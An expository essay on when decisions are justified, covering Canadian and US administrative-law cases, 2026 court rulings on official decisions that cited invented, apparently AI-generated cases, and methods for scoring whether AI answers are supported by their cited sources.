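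In June 2025 seven of the nine Supreme Court judges disagreed. The tribunal had relied on earlier cases instead of working through the statute, and the majority found that those cases could not justify the decision. One interpreted an older statute, and others simply followed that case. Another concerned a visa that the authorities had revoked, not one that expired while its holder waited for a hearing. Daly notes in *A Pepa Talk on Reasonableness Review and Remedies* that the tribunal dismissed a case under the older statute that favoured Pepa but treated an unfavourable one as binding.

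An old case might still have been relevant, but the tribunal was wrong to assume so without explaining why. Torys' *Don't just do it—justify it!* (2025) lists two further failures. The tribunal did not test its reading against the text, context and purpose of the law, and it gave too little thought to the consequences for Pepa, whose family was now in Canada.

Even judges and lawyers who accept the outcome describe the flaws differently. York University's *Reasonable Findings, Questionable Remedies* (2025) places the case among those where the law cannot support the reasoning. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2025), a summary by the court's staff, also finds a lack of internal rationality. Under *Vavilov*, judges need not decide which label fits. Graders who want to report separate totals for each kind of flaw would have to decide, and would probably often disagree.

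The two dissenting judges thought the tribunal's decision was reasonable. In their view, the change of statute made no difference, and the case about a revoked visa was really about whether a visa was still valid. So they disagreed with the majority about how strongly the same sources supported the same answer, and therefore about W.

### State Farm

American judges review an agency's reasoning under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them to set aside action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, insists that they must first decide, without deferring to the agency, whether the law allows it to act. An American court in a case like Vavilov's would therefore decide for itself what the disputed phrase means, and would review the agency's reasons only on questions of fact and policy. Canadian judges usually review an agency's reading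 of the law for reasonableness as well.

The leading case on that review is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had required carmakers to install "passive restraints", which protect occupants without any action on their part. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. The department expected about 60% of new cars to have airbags, and estimated that the rule would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

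By 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic belts in nearly all their cars, and most of these belts would be easy to detach. The department's road safety agency reasoned that many people would detach them and leave them detached. The agency could no longer be confident that the rule would save many lives, and compliance would cost about a billion dollars, so the agency withdrew the rule before it took effect.

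The court listed four failures that normally make a rule arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. It would have done so here if it had withdrawn the rule to reward a carmaker for supporting the president.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation ran counter to the evidence. An example would be citing the cost of airbags as prohibitive when every study in the file found them cheap.
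- Its conclusion was so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

All nine judges found the second failure, because the agency had not discussed requiring airbags instead if detachable belts were the problem, even though its own rule already accepted airbags as effective. Five also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly. An automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, while an ordinary one has to be fastened each time, so inertia might lead more people to wear belts. The other four thought the agency's doubts about detachable belts were reasonable.

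The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had to reconsider, keep the rule, or amend it in line with its own analysis, but the court did not decide whether cars should have airbags. After the agency reconsidered, a new rule required passive restraints in all new cars after a phase-in that began in September 1986, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice. But the court's ruling would have been just as sound if the agency had come back with a good argument for having no rule.

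### Chenery and the reasons given at the time

In court, the carmakers defended the agency's decision with arguments about airbags in small cars and public hostility. The judges disregarded these arguments, however good they might have been, because the agency had not made them when it withdrew the rule.

This principle comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). While a utility company was reorganising, its managers bought some of its preferred shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, relying on fairness rules from earlier court cases. The Supreme Court found that those rules did not forbid the purchases. The Commission also defended its order with arguments from its own experience of reorganisations, but it had not based the order on them, so the court sent the case back. The Commission then made the same decision based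 on that experience and the statute it administered, and the court upheld it in 1947.

The Commission reached the same outcome both times. If the reasons that succeeded in 1947 were already available in 1943, the first order was justifiable but not justified. A grader who supplied better reasons than the Commission gave would have passed both orders and missed the difference.

### Which reasons are admissible

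These doctrines fix much of R, the set of admissible reasons, before anyone weighs the reasons. Statutes exclude some considerations, such as a carmaker's political support, however relevant an official may find them. They also rank sources, so an official can't ignore a binding court decision in favour of an internal guideline. The reasons are also limited by the evidence the official had at the time, because later discoveries don't show that the original reasoning was sound.

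Judges decide for themselves whether a source is relevant. Daly emphasises that the majority in *Pepa* did not defer to the tribunal on whether the old cases applied, and he thinks it was right not to, because the tribunal had offered no reasons to defer to. People who score AI answers also have to judge relevance for themselves, because otherwise a model could justify nearly any answer by citing an authentic but irrelevant source.

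Torys concludes from *Pepa* that officials have more to justify when a decision is especially harsh. Yet *Vavilov* treats reasonableness as a single standard that does not become stricter or looser with the context. These positions are consistent if harsh consequences add to what the reasons must address without changing s. An evaluator could instead raise s for medical or immigration questions, but would then need to decide by how much. It is easier to check whether an answer discusses the consequences.

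### Good reasons for a poor decision

Gersen and Vermeule, in *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), argue that courts should ask much less of agencies than *State Farm* suggests. Agencies have limited time, money and information. A rational agency will sometimes stop collecting evidence before it knows the best answer, because finding it would take more time and money than the improvement is worth. When no amount of research would settle the matter, it may have to choose an assumption more or less arbitrarily. So an agency can have good reasons for deciding inaccurately, or even arbitrarily. Judges who demand a full explanation of why the chosen policy is best may push the agency into delay and needless study.

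They propose that judges ask only whether the agency acted on reasons, and that judges accept reasons of this practical kind. They also argue that the Supreme Court already does this. Agencies won 92% of the 64 challenges of this type that the Court decided on the merits from its 1982 term onward, which makes *State Farm* an exception.

The win rate is weak evidence for how strict review is in general. The Supreme Court picks its cases, and agencies that expect judges to read their reasons will write better ones, so they can win often even when review is strict.

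The point about limited resources is stronger, but judges can still review reasons while accepting it. An agency can write that it lacks data on a question, that a study would take two years, and that it has chosen the safer assumption in the meantime. Judges can check whether that is plausible. The agency in *State Farm* could have given such a reason for leaving airbags aside, but it gave none. Gersen and Vermeule show that R should include the time and resources that deciding takes. For an AI answer, "the three documents I found don't settle this, so I have assumed the lower limit" can be an adequate justification if a quick estimate is enough for the user's task. It would not be adequate if the user had asked for a figure to put on a tax return.

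### When only one answer is reasonable

The other criticism is that judges decide the question themselves while saying they are reviewing reasons. *Mason* (2023) strengthened this criticism. The government wanted to exclude a foreign national from Canada on "security grounds" after he allegedly fired a gun during an argument in a bar. The tribunal held that violence could count even if it had no link to national security. The Supreme Court found this unreasonable because the tribunal had overlooked parts of the statute and the risk of sending refugees back to persecution. It then held that the only reasonable reading required a link to national security.

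The same thing happened in *Pepa*. Six judges found fault with the tribunal's use of old cases, then interpreted the statute themselves and concluded that the only reasonable reading let Pepa appeal. Daly calls this approach "stark-naked correctness review". Justice Rowe agreed that the tribunal's reasons were inadequate but would have sent the question back. Other parts of immigration law also refer to people who "hold" documents, and he thought the tribunal would be better at foreseeing how a new reading would affect those parts. He warned that courts could slip into correcting the decisions they dislike and deferring to the ones they like.

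SEAR's *issue 185 june 29 2025* (2025), from a newsletter on Canadian administrative law, objects that in *Mason* the Supreme Court also faulted the tribunal for ignoring arguments nobody had raised. It describes a pattern across *Mason*, *Pepa* and a 2024 case about confidential cabinet letters. Daly finds it increasingly hard to ignore that whenever the Court calls an agency's reading of the law unreasonable, the Court also finds that only one reading was possible.

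The majority in *Pepa* replied that legislatures usually write with a definite purpose, so some questions will have only one reasonable answer, especially if they are narrow, the wording is precise and there are few options. Sending such a question back would waste everyone's time, and Pepa had already waited years. SEAR accepts the principle but points out that the majority itself had called the word "holds" open-ended.

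When only one answer is reasonable, a decision can't be justifiable without also being correct. Competition mathematics is like this, but that doesn't show that justifiability and correctness are the same for other questions. To find out that only one answer is reasonable, a court has to work through the whole question, which reasonableness review is supposed to avoid. The majority in *Pepa* found the tribunal's reasons inadequate without needing to know what "holds" meant, because the old cases concerned a different statute and the tribunal hadn't explained why they still applied.

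Other flaws are harder to find without some view of the answer. Under *Vavilov*, ignoring part of a statute is serious only if the official might well have reached a different result by considering it. To judge that, a reader has to think about how the ignored part affects the answer, which means starting to decide the question, though she doesn't have to settle it.

An evaluator can test for the slide that Justice Rowe feared by having people grade the same set of justifications, after asking each of them privately which answer they think is right. If the graders consistently pass justifications for answers they agree with and fail the others, their scores for justification measure their opinions about correctness.

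### Reasons that a model wrote

Whether text from a language model can satisfy a legal duty to give reasons depends on what the duty is for. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada said that reasons explain how and why an official made a decision, show people that somebody considered their arguments, protect against arbitrariness and let courts check the decision. The court added that writing reasons makes officials examine their own thinking more carefully.

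A model's text can serve some of these purposes as well as a person's. If it cites the right evidence and draws a conclusion that follows from it, a judge can check it in the usual way. Officials also don't have to write every word themselves. The Registrar relied on a junior analyst's report, and the court reviewed the report's analysis as the basis of her decision. An official who reads a model's draft, tests it against the file and adopts it before deciding seems to be in a similar position.

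The case is different if the official decides first and then asks a model for supporting reasons. She loses the benefit of thinking the matter through, and the text no longer explains how she decided. *Vavilov* forbids officials to "reverse-engineer" a desired outcome by adopting a reading of the law they know to be inferior. *Chenery* excludes reasons that appear only after the decision. But a model can produce plausible reasons within seconds, before the official signs anything, so the date on the document shows little about whether those reasons guided her. Judges who have only a well-argued text may be unable to tell these two uses of a model apart. Courts have begun to hear cases about AI-generated reasons, and in addition to the text, they need evidence of how the official used the model.

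Another proposal is to justify the system rather than each of its outputs. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), Coglianese and Lehr argued that American agencies using machine learning could often meet their duty by explaining what they designed an algorithm to do and showing that it does this reliably. That may suit a rule that applies to thousands of cases at once, but it fits less well with *Vavilov*, which requires officials to justify a decision to the individual concerned.

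### A checklist for AI answers

The Supreme Court of Canada warned that its list of relevant considerations is not a checklist, because their importance varies from case to case. Graders scoring hundreds of answers need more uniform criteria, even though they are less sensitive to context. The questions below adapt the court's approach, with additions from the American cases. Before using these questions, the evaluator has to specify R, including its cut-off date, and decide how serious a flaw must be for an answer to fail.

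Suppose an adviser in 2019 asks an assistant whether someone in Pepa's position can appeal. The assistant is allowed to use the statute and published decisions. The adviser mentions that the client's visa was valid when she arrived, and that her lawyer wrote to the authorities two months before the hearing to try to resolve the matter. The assistant replies, "No. Only a person who holds a visa can appeal, and earlier decisions confirm that someone whose visa is no longer valid has no right to appeal." It cites the case on the older statute and the case on the revoked visa.

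| Question for the grader | Result for this answer |
|---|---|
| Are all the sources in R? | Yes. Both cases are published decisions. |
| Does each source bear on this question, or does the answer explain why it should? | No. One case concerns another statute and the other a revoked visa, and the answer mentions neither difference. |
| Does the conclusion follow from the stated reasons? | Yes, if the cases mean what the answer claims. |
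| Does anything in R contradict the stated reasons? | Partly. A case under the older statute points the other way. |
| Does the answer deal with points that could change the result, including those the user raised? | No. It ignores the possibility that a visa valid on arrival is enough. |
| Is any flaw central to the answer? | Yes. The cited cases are its main support. |

The answer is not justified. The grader should reach this verdict from what the assistant wrote and the sources in R, without filling the gaps with her own arguments. She doesn't need to know that the Supreme Court ruled for Pepa six years later, and the verdict would be the same if the Court had ruled against Pepa.

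A better answer with the same conclusion would point out that the law uses the present tense, admit that the old cases differ from this one, explain why they might still apply, and address the argument about the date of arrival. Many graders would have passed it in 2019, and the two dissenting judges probably would too. The majority in *Pepa* would not, since it held that only the opposite reading was reasonable. Graders can settle most of the checklist by comparing the answer with its sources, but their verdicts on this better answer would depend on how strongly they think the statute favours one reading.

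## Court cases on official decisions that rested on AI-generated reasons

An official's decision may be right even when the reasons given for it fail, and a court then has to choose what to do with the decision. In the second half of 2026, judges in England, India, South Africa and Australia faced this choice because officials had relied on legal cases that do not exist. One of the officials admitted using AI, while in other disputes AI use is only the likely explanation.

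When a decision cites invented cases, the only question left is the remedy, because a ruling that no court gave can't support the decision. In *Pepa*, by contrast, the Canadian judges disagreed about how strongly old rulings supported the tribunal.

### An invented case that made no difference

In April 2024 police in England arrested a boy over an allegation that he had raped his younger sister when he was 11. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided in October 2025 to charge him, and his solicitors asked for a review. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), a senior prosecutor decided on 21 April 2026 to continue the prosecution. Her written record of the decision referred three times to a nonexistent 2024 ruling, *R v J*. The boy's lawyers discovered that the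 ruling did not exist after the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October, 13 days before the High Court heard his challenge, *R (LYC) v DPP*.

The judgment doesn't mention AI. According to the Guardian, the citation came from an AI summary in internet search results. The CPS blamed online legal research.

The prosecutor said she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision, *R v JTB*. The boy's lawyers answered that her legal points weren't in that case either, contradicted CPS guidance and were wrong in law. The judges called the matter "unsatisfactory", then asked whether it affected the outcome of the boy's challenge and wrote, "Our firm answer is no" (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). His barrister had accepted that the real question was whether any of the principles in the record was wrong in law or contrary to guidance, and that several were uncontroversial.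 The judges rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others and dismissed the claim.

The judges checked whether the prosecutor's statements of law were correct. They did not decide whether prosecuting the boy was the right choice, which is a judgment for prosecutors and may have no single correct answer. A true statement of law stays true when someone cites the wrong case for it, so the judges found no errors in her reasoning that came from the invented case.

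This is a smaller repair than the one the US Supreme Court refused to make in *Chenery*, where the agency wanted to defend its order with a new argument. Here the prosecutor's argument stayed the same, and only the authority for some of its steps changed. But the barrister's concession meant the judges did not have to consider whether the prosecutor's citing a case she could not have read cast doubt on the rest of her work.

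Some gaps can't be repaired this way. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2011), a case summary from an association of London solicitors, describes a decision to prosecute a 14-year-old girl for allegedly abusing her two younger sisters. A group of agencies had reported that prosecution was not in any of the children's best interests. The High Court quashed the decision because it was unclear whether the prosecutor had properly taken that concern into account. Judges can't look up how a prosecutor would have weighed the interests of three children the way they can look up whether a statement of law is true.

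### India's rule against any invented authority

The Supreme Court of India has been much stricter. In July 2026, it ruled on an insolvency case that a bank had brought against Essel Infraprojects, in which the company tribunal had relied on invented precedents. The news agency IANS (2026) reported in *SC Warns Against AI-Generated Fake Judgments, Orders Zero Tolerance* that the court set aside both the tribunal's order and a later order from the appeal tribunal, and gave the company tribunal two weeks to decide the case again.

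The court applied the same rule in September to a customs penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees. A customs official in Surat had imposed it on Vijay Gadiya for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown ones, which carry a lower tariff. Gadiya's lawyers argued that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles in the official's order. According to Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, the judges looked up the authorities themselves and found that some cases did not exist or had fake citations, and that others were real but did not establish what the official claimed.

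The government's lawyer did not contest the point about the citations. The judges thought it "unnecessary" to consider whether Gadiya deserved the penalty. They quoted the July ruling, under which a decision that relies on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". That ruling applies whether or not the invented material influenced the result, and even "an iota" of it is enough. The court set the penalty aside and ordered a different officer of the same rank to make a new decision. It left any disciplinary action to the official's superiors.

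Gadiya may still have to pay, because the new officer can impose the same penalty with genuine reasons, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission repeated its order after *Chenery*. Officials can also still use AI under the rule. Datta accepted that it can speed up decisions, provided it only assists the person deciding.

Gadiya had already lost an appeal to the Gujarat High Court in January, which left the order and its invented cases in place. By August the same court was dealing with another AI-assisted order, from a state tax officer. Thyagarajan reports in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* that the authorities the officer cited either did not exist or had nothing to do with the dispute. The officer, who was on probation, apologised, admitted drafting the order with AI and blamed his inexperience.

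The High Court quashed the officer's order cancelling a firm's goods and services tax registration, along with the proceedings on appeal, according to Live Law's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026). The judges found that he had relied "exclusively" on AI-generated case law. If so, the order had no support without the invented and irrelevant cases, and even a court with a milder rule than India's would have had good grounds to quash it. The judges also made the state's new instructions on AI a court order, so an officer who ignores them risks punishment for contempt.

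Sometimes an agency agrees to scrap its own order and reconsider the matter, as the customs department did in a case that Joshi describes in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments*.

### Decisions with other faults

The ruling of the Johannesburg Labour Court in October 2026 looks like another example of the strict approach, but the outcome was also wrong in law. South Africa's state postal company had been in business rescue since 2023, a form of protection for companies in financial difficulty that generally bars legal proceedings against them. Six workers it had dismissed wanted their jobs back. A commissioner at the state body that arbitrates labour disputes allowed their claims to go ahead, relying on a 2023 judgment that he considered decisive.

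Broughton (2026), in *Labour Court slams CCMA commissioner for relying on AI hallucination*, reports that Judge Snyman could not find the judgment the commissioner had cited, and that the citation belonged to a case about immigration and spousal visas. He concluded that the commissioner must have relied on AI without checking it, and called this a "fundamental failure of justice". He also found that the law on business rescue barred the claims, which made the commissioner's ruling a "nullity". He stopped the arbitration while a full review of the ruling continues. The workers can pursue their claims once the business rescue ends.

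If the cited judgment had been real and had stated the commissioner's reading of the law, the outcome might also have been right. Without such authority, both the reasons and the outcome failed. The case therefore can't show what the court would do if a decision relied on an invented citation but reached a sound result.

The Tasmanian case has the same limitation. A jury convicted Susan Neill-Fraser of murdering her partner. She left prison on parole in 2022 and has always said she is innocent. In December 2024 the Parole Board barred her from saying so to the media. After she challenged the ban, the board widened it in May 2025 to cover social media, podcasts and communication through third parties. SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026) describes a document in which the board's secretary gave reasons for the restriction and cited earlier decisions. In August 2026 her lawyers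 told the Supreme Court of Tasmania that those decisions did not exist.

The board withdrew the ban that month. On 15 September the state conceded that the board had relied on the document, treated Neill-Fraser unfairly, and imposed conditions that were unclear and legally unreasonable. The court declared the conditions invalid. Because of these concessions, the judge did not have to decide whether the invented cases would have been enough to invalidate them.

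By then the restrictions had been in force for about 20 months, and a declaration could not restore her chance to speak during that time. An earlier check of the citations might have preserved it, if she or her lawyers had been able to see them. A duty to give reasons does little to protect people who can read the reasons only after the decision has taken effect. The boy in England also waited more than five months for the record that cited *R v J*.

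### Accurate labels and an unlawful decision

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut spending, had used ChatGPT to label grants as related or unrelated to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to give reasons for the labels. These reasons were descriptions of the grants, which could be accurate or inaccurate, and they included no invented judgments.

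In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge McMahon ruled for the grant holders in May 2026 on three grounds: the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and DOGE officials had the decisive say over which grants to end, although no statute gave them that power. The plaintiffs had also argued that the mass cancellation was arbitrary and capricious, the standard from *State Farm*, because nobody had considered the grants individually. McMahon did not base her judgment on that argument.

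None of the three grounds depends on whether the labels were accurate. One cancelled grant, for example, supported a book about Black women's experiences and social institutions. A label connecting that project with diversity could be accurate, but the government may not cancel a grant because it dislikes the viewpoint it associates with the project. In the terms used for scoring answers, even a true label is not an admissible reason here, so it does not support the decision.

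The third ground concerns who had the authority to decide. Congress gave authority over grants to the agency's chair, with advice from a council of 26 private citizens. McMahon describes how applications normally pass through expert panels, staff and the council before they reach the chair. The law gave DOGE's officials no authority over grants, however good their reasons were. Correctness and justifiability don't measure whether the decision-maker had authority, so an evaluator of AI systems that make decisions would have to check this separately.

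Sending the grant cancellations back for better rationales would therefore not have made them lawful. They would have needed a lawful purpose and a different decision-maker, whereas Gadiya's penalty could become lawful if a new officer found genuine authorities for it.

| Decision | Who gave the reasons | What was wrong | Did the court ask whether the outcome was right? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
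| Prosecution of a child (England) | Senior prosecutor | Cited an invented case | It checked the principles of law but did not decide afresh whether to prosecute | Decision stood |
| Customs penalty (India) | Customs official | Cited invented cases and misused real ones | No, it called the merits unnecessary | Set aside, new officer to decide |
| Tax registration (Gujarat) | Probationary tax officer | Relied on invented and irrelevant cases | Unclear | Quashed |
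| Labour arbitration (Johannesburg) | Arbitration commissioner | Relied on an invented case | Yes, and found it wrong in law | Arbitration stopped, review pending |
| Parole conditions (Tasmania) | Parole Board, using its secretary's document | Relied on invented cases, among other faults | No need, because the state conceded | Declared invalid |
| Humanities grants (US) | DOGE staff, using ChatGPT | Discriminated by viewpoint and lacked authority | The accuracy of the labels did not matter | Judgment for the grant holders |

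### Whether a sound outcome should stand

Only the English case and the customs penalty allow a clear comparison of the two approaches. Let F be the invented material in the justification j. Under the Indian rule, a decision stands only if F is empty. Under a more lenient rule, a court would delete F and ask whether the rest of j supports the decision to the standard s. The English judges were more lenient still, because they kept the principles that the prosecutor had drawn from *R v J* and asked whether the actual law contradicted them. Under the most lenient rule, a court would ignore j and ask only whether the decision is justifiable from R, the full set of admissible reasons. This is roughly what *Chenery* and *Vavilov* forbid.

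The main argument for quashing a decision even if its outcome was correct is that the official owed the person reasons. A guilty defendant is entitled to a fair hearing, and a carer or a taxpayer is likewise entitled to know why an official ruled against her, even if the ruling is right. An invented case defeats the purpose of giving reasons more thoroughly than a weak argument does, because she can answer a weak argument but may spend days looking for a case that doesn't exist.

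An invented citation also gives reason to doubt the rest of the decision, because the official can't have read that case and may not have read the others. The judges in Gadiya's case looked further and found that the official had cited real cases for points they did not establish. Judge Snyman said arbitrators who use AI must confirm that a case exists and then read it. Checking only that cases exist would have missed some of the errors in the customs order.

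On the other hand, a new decision with the same result helps nobody much and delays everyone. The boy in England was 14 by the time of the judgment, and the alleged victim had been waiting too. In the Indian insolvency case, a bank and a company had to go through the dispute again because of the tribunal's mistake. English law gives this argument considerable weight. Since 2015, a statute has required judges to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome for the claimant would have been much the same without the fault, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting it.

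The strength of this argument depends on how well judges can predict the result of a new decision. Suppose 100 decisions cite invented cases, and a fresh decision would change the result in 10 of them. Quashing all of them means making 100 new decisions to correct 10. If judges instead send back only those they expect to change, and their predictions are right 90% of the time, they order about 18 new decisions and correct 9 of the 10. If their predictions are right 60% of the time, they order about 42 and correct only 6. Their accuracy is probably closer to 90% when the invented case supports a point of law, and closer to 60% when it supports a judgment about evidence or somebody's best interests.

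Strict courts also want to deter officials from relying on unchecked AI output, since an official has less reason to verify her sources if she expects judges to uphold her conclusion anyway. But courts and employers can punish carelessness without cancelling the decision. The Gujarat High Court threatened officers with contempt, and the Supreme Court of India left the customs official's superiors free to act against him. Those measures fall on the person who made the mistake, while a new hearing also burdens people who did nothing wrong.

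The English approach therefore seems better when an isolated bad citation supports a correct statement of law, provided that someone has checked the other sources. If the invented material supported an exercise of discretion, the court should send the matter back, because a judge who confirmed the outcome would be exercising that discretion herself. This would cover many of the cases that India's rule catches, since an official deciding on a penalty, for example, often has some choice about its size. But it would leave in place a long and careful decision that contains one invented footnote. India's rule would make that decision void, which gives losing parties there a strong incentive to search for such a footnote.

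### New attempts by an AI system

If a checker finds an invented source in an AI answer about benefits, the system can usually try again within seconds, so the time a rerun takes is a poor reason to let the answer stand.

How the system tries again matters more. If a developer tells it to keep the answer and replace the bad citation, it will seek support for a conclusion it has already reached, which *Vavilov* forbids officials to do. The order to give Gadiya's case to a different officer suggests a better method, which is to give the question and the admissible sources, without the first answer, to a fresh run of the model or to a different model. If it reached the same conclusion from genuine sources, the user would have a justified answer. Agreement between two runs of the same model would still be weak evidence that the answer is correct, because both could make the same mistake.

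An evaluator should score the model's first attempt as well as the repaired answer. If a service shows only repaired answers, users may see few invented citations even if the model invents them often. The first score measures how the model performs without the checker, while the second measures the whole service and is the only one that describes the answers people receive.

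## Support from cited sources

A grader can expose an invented case by searching for it, but when a cited source exists, someone has to read it to check whether it supports the statement. The relation between a statement and its cited source is called attribution. Researchers know how to measure it better than any other part of justification, and they can score it without an answer key.

Attribution is narrower than J, the score for justifiability, because it depends only on the sources that the answer cites, while J depends on the whole set R of admissible reasons. An answer can match its source perfectly even if everything else in R contradicts it.

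### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a protocol that much later work builds on. A sentence is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if a typical reader would agree that it holds "according to" the cited text. Evaluators set the standard of support, s, by choosing how confident the reader has to be.

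One of their examples is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, which came out in November 1968. The user asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". A rater first decides, without seeing the source, whether the reply is clear. This reply is clear because "he" can only mean Harrison. Raters don't see the source at this stage because they might use it to guess what a vague reply meant.

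The interface then shows the source, which gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date. The rater reads the reply as a complete claim about Harrison's age when the album came out and checks whether the source supports all of it. The two dates show that he was 25, so the reply passes. Five raters judge each reply, and the majority decides.

One unsupported detail is enough to fail a reply. In an example from the raters' instructions, a reply puts the opening of the New York subway in "late 1904", but the source gives only the year. The reply fails even though it is true (the subway opened that October).

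Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to ignore whether the source is "correct or trustworthy" and leave that to a separate evaluation. Raters also ignore whether the reply is relevant to the question. When a user asked in what era the British invasion in music happened, one system listed the leading bands but gave no date. Its reply passed because the source listed the same bands.

When a small language model could see the source, 88% of its clear replies passed, compared with 25% when the same kind of model had to answer without it. People wrote the reference summaries of news articles, but only 54% of the clear ones passed. One summary, based on a news site's own highlights, added that Blackpool's football team was bottom of its league. The article did not mention this, probably because the journalist expected readers to know it already.

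Pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 92% of their attribution judgments, depending on the task. The raters agreed less often with two experts, on 86% of judgments for summaries and 78% for conversational replies. Many of their disagreements with the experts were about ambiguous names. For example, the raters accepted a source that mentioned only "mayer" as support for a claim about John Mayer, but the experts did not.

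### Citation recall and precision

An AIS judgment covers a whole reply, so it can't show which citations in a long answer are at fault. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced finer scores with a benchmark called ALCE. Systems have to use a large collection of short passages to answer 3,000 questions, citing up to three passages for each sentence.

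Let φ(P, x) be 1 if the text P supports sentence x, and 0 if it does not. Suppose x cites a set of passages K. The two scores are then:

- **Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence if K is not empty and φ(K, x) = 1, with all the passages in K joined together. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, x) = 0 and the other passages in K still support x without it. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

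Suppose an assistant answers a question about Carer's Allowance in four sentences with five citations to passages A, B, C and D.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| You must spend at least 35 hours a week caring. | A gives this rule. B is about changing your address. | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| Earning £300 after deductions costs you that week's benefit. | C gives a lower weekly limit. D explains that the benefit stops in any week above the limit. | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
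| Officials can average earnings that go up and down. | A does not mention averaging. | 0 | A: 0 |
| You can ask the department to reconsider its decision. | None | 0 | No citations |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. Neither C nor D alone supports the second sentence, but both count because removing either would leave it unsupported. All four sentences are true. If the assistant also cited the 1996 regulation for the third sentence, recall would rise to 75% and precision to 67%, even though the answer's wording would stay the same.

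Small changes in the definition of citation precision can change scores considerably. ALCE's precision score gives no credit to a citation that supports only part of a sentence if the rest has no support. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) compares this definition with a revised one. In one set-up, answers from GPT-3.5 scored 39.5% on ALCE's definition and 72.3% on the revised one.

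### How automatic checkers decide

Even with practice, human raters in the AIS study needed over a minute to rate a conversational reply and more than four minutes to rate a news summary. ALCE therefore computes φ with a natural language inference model, a network trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether the first entails the second. Its input is the cited passages followed by the sentence, and its output is 1 or 0. It matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

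Other evaluations use a model to judge whether the passage supports the sentence. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of checker on claims from seven datasets. Half the claims were supported, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-3.5 scored around 80% after training on similar examples, and some smaller models did slightly better. Without such training, GPT-4 averaged between 67% and 79%, depending on the test set and whether it reasoned first.

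Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two thirds, the model had overlooked a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. Another 27% arose because the human raters had seen a whole web page while the model had only an excerpt. The rater and the model were therefore judging the claim against different texts, so both could have been right.

On questions written by experts, GPT-4 accepted unsupported claims much more often than it rejected supported ones. When it answered without reasoning first, wrong acceptances made up 33% of all its verdicts and wrong rejections 8%. One possible cause is that a model judge accepts a claim because it is true, even when the passage doesn't support it. If so, its support score partly measures correctness. An evaluator could test for this by giving the judge true claims with passages that don't support them, and false claims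 with passages that do.

Checker errors also make systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a checker is right 80% of the time on both supported and unsupported sentences. A system that supports 90% of its sentences would score 74%, and one that supports 70% would score 62%. A real gap of 20 points would shrink to 12.

Checkers have improved since 2024. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads a whole report for context, searches for documents and checks the details in each one. This checker scores close to the maximum on older fact-checking datasets. On claims from AI-written research reports, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an earlier checker. However, it compares claims with the wider literature as well as the cited source, so its results show little about how well current checkers measure attribution alone.

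The human labels used to test checkers can themselves be unreliable. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four fifths of those claims lacked support, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 80%.

The specialists did much better as auditors. Whenever a model's answer differed from a label, the model had to submit evidence, and a specialist decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The correct answers to those claims were known in advance, so the specialists must have been judging better, not just agreeing with the models more often.

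### Truth and support scored on the same answers

ALCE scores both correctness and citations. For one of its question sets, correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response. ChatGPT scored 40.4% when it answered from five retrieved passages, and 38.3% when it answered from memory and a program added citations afterwards. Citation recall was 73.6% in the first case and 26.7% in the second, so an evaluator who measured only correctness would have missed nearly all of the difference.

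Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT write four responses to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall. Recall rose to 84.8%, while correctness stayed almost the same at 40.2%. But the two scores were somewhat related. LLaMA-13B, a weaker model, scored only 26.9% for correctness and 10.6% for recall.

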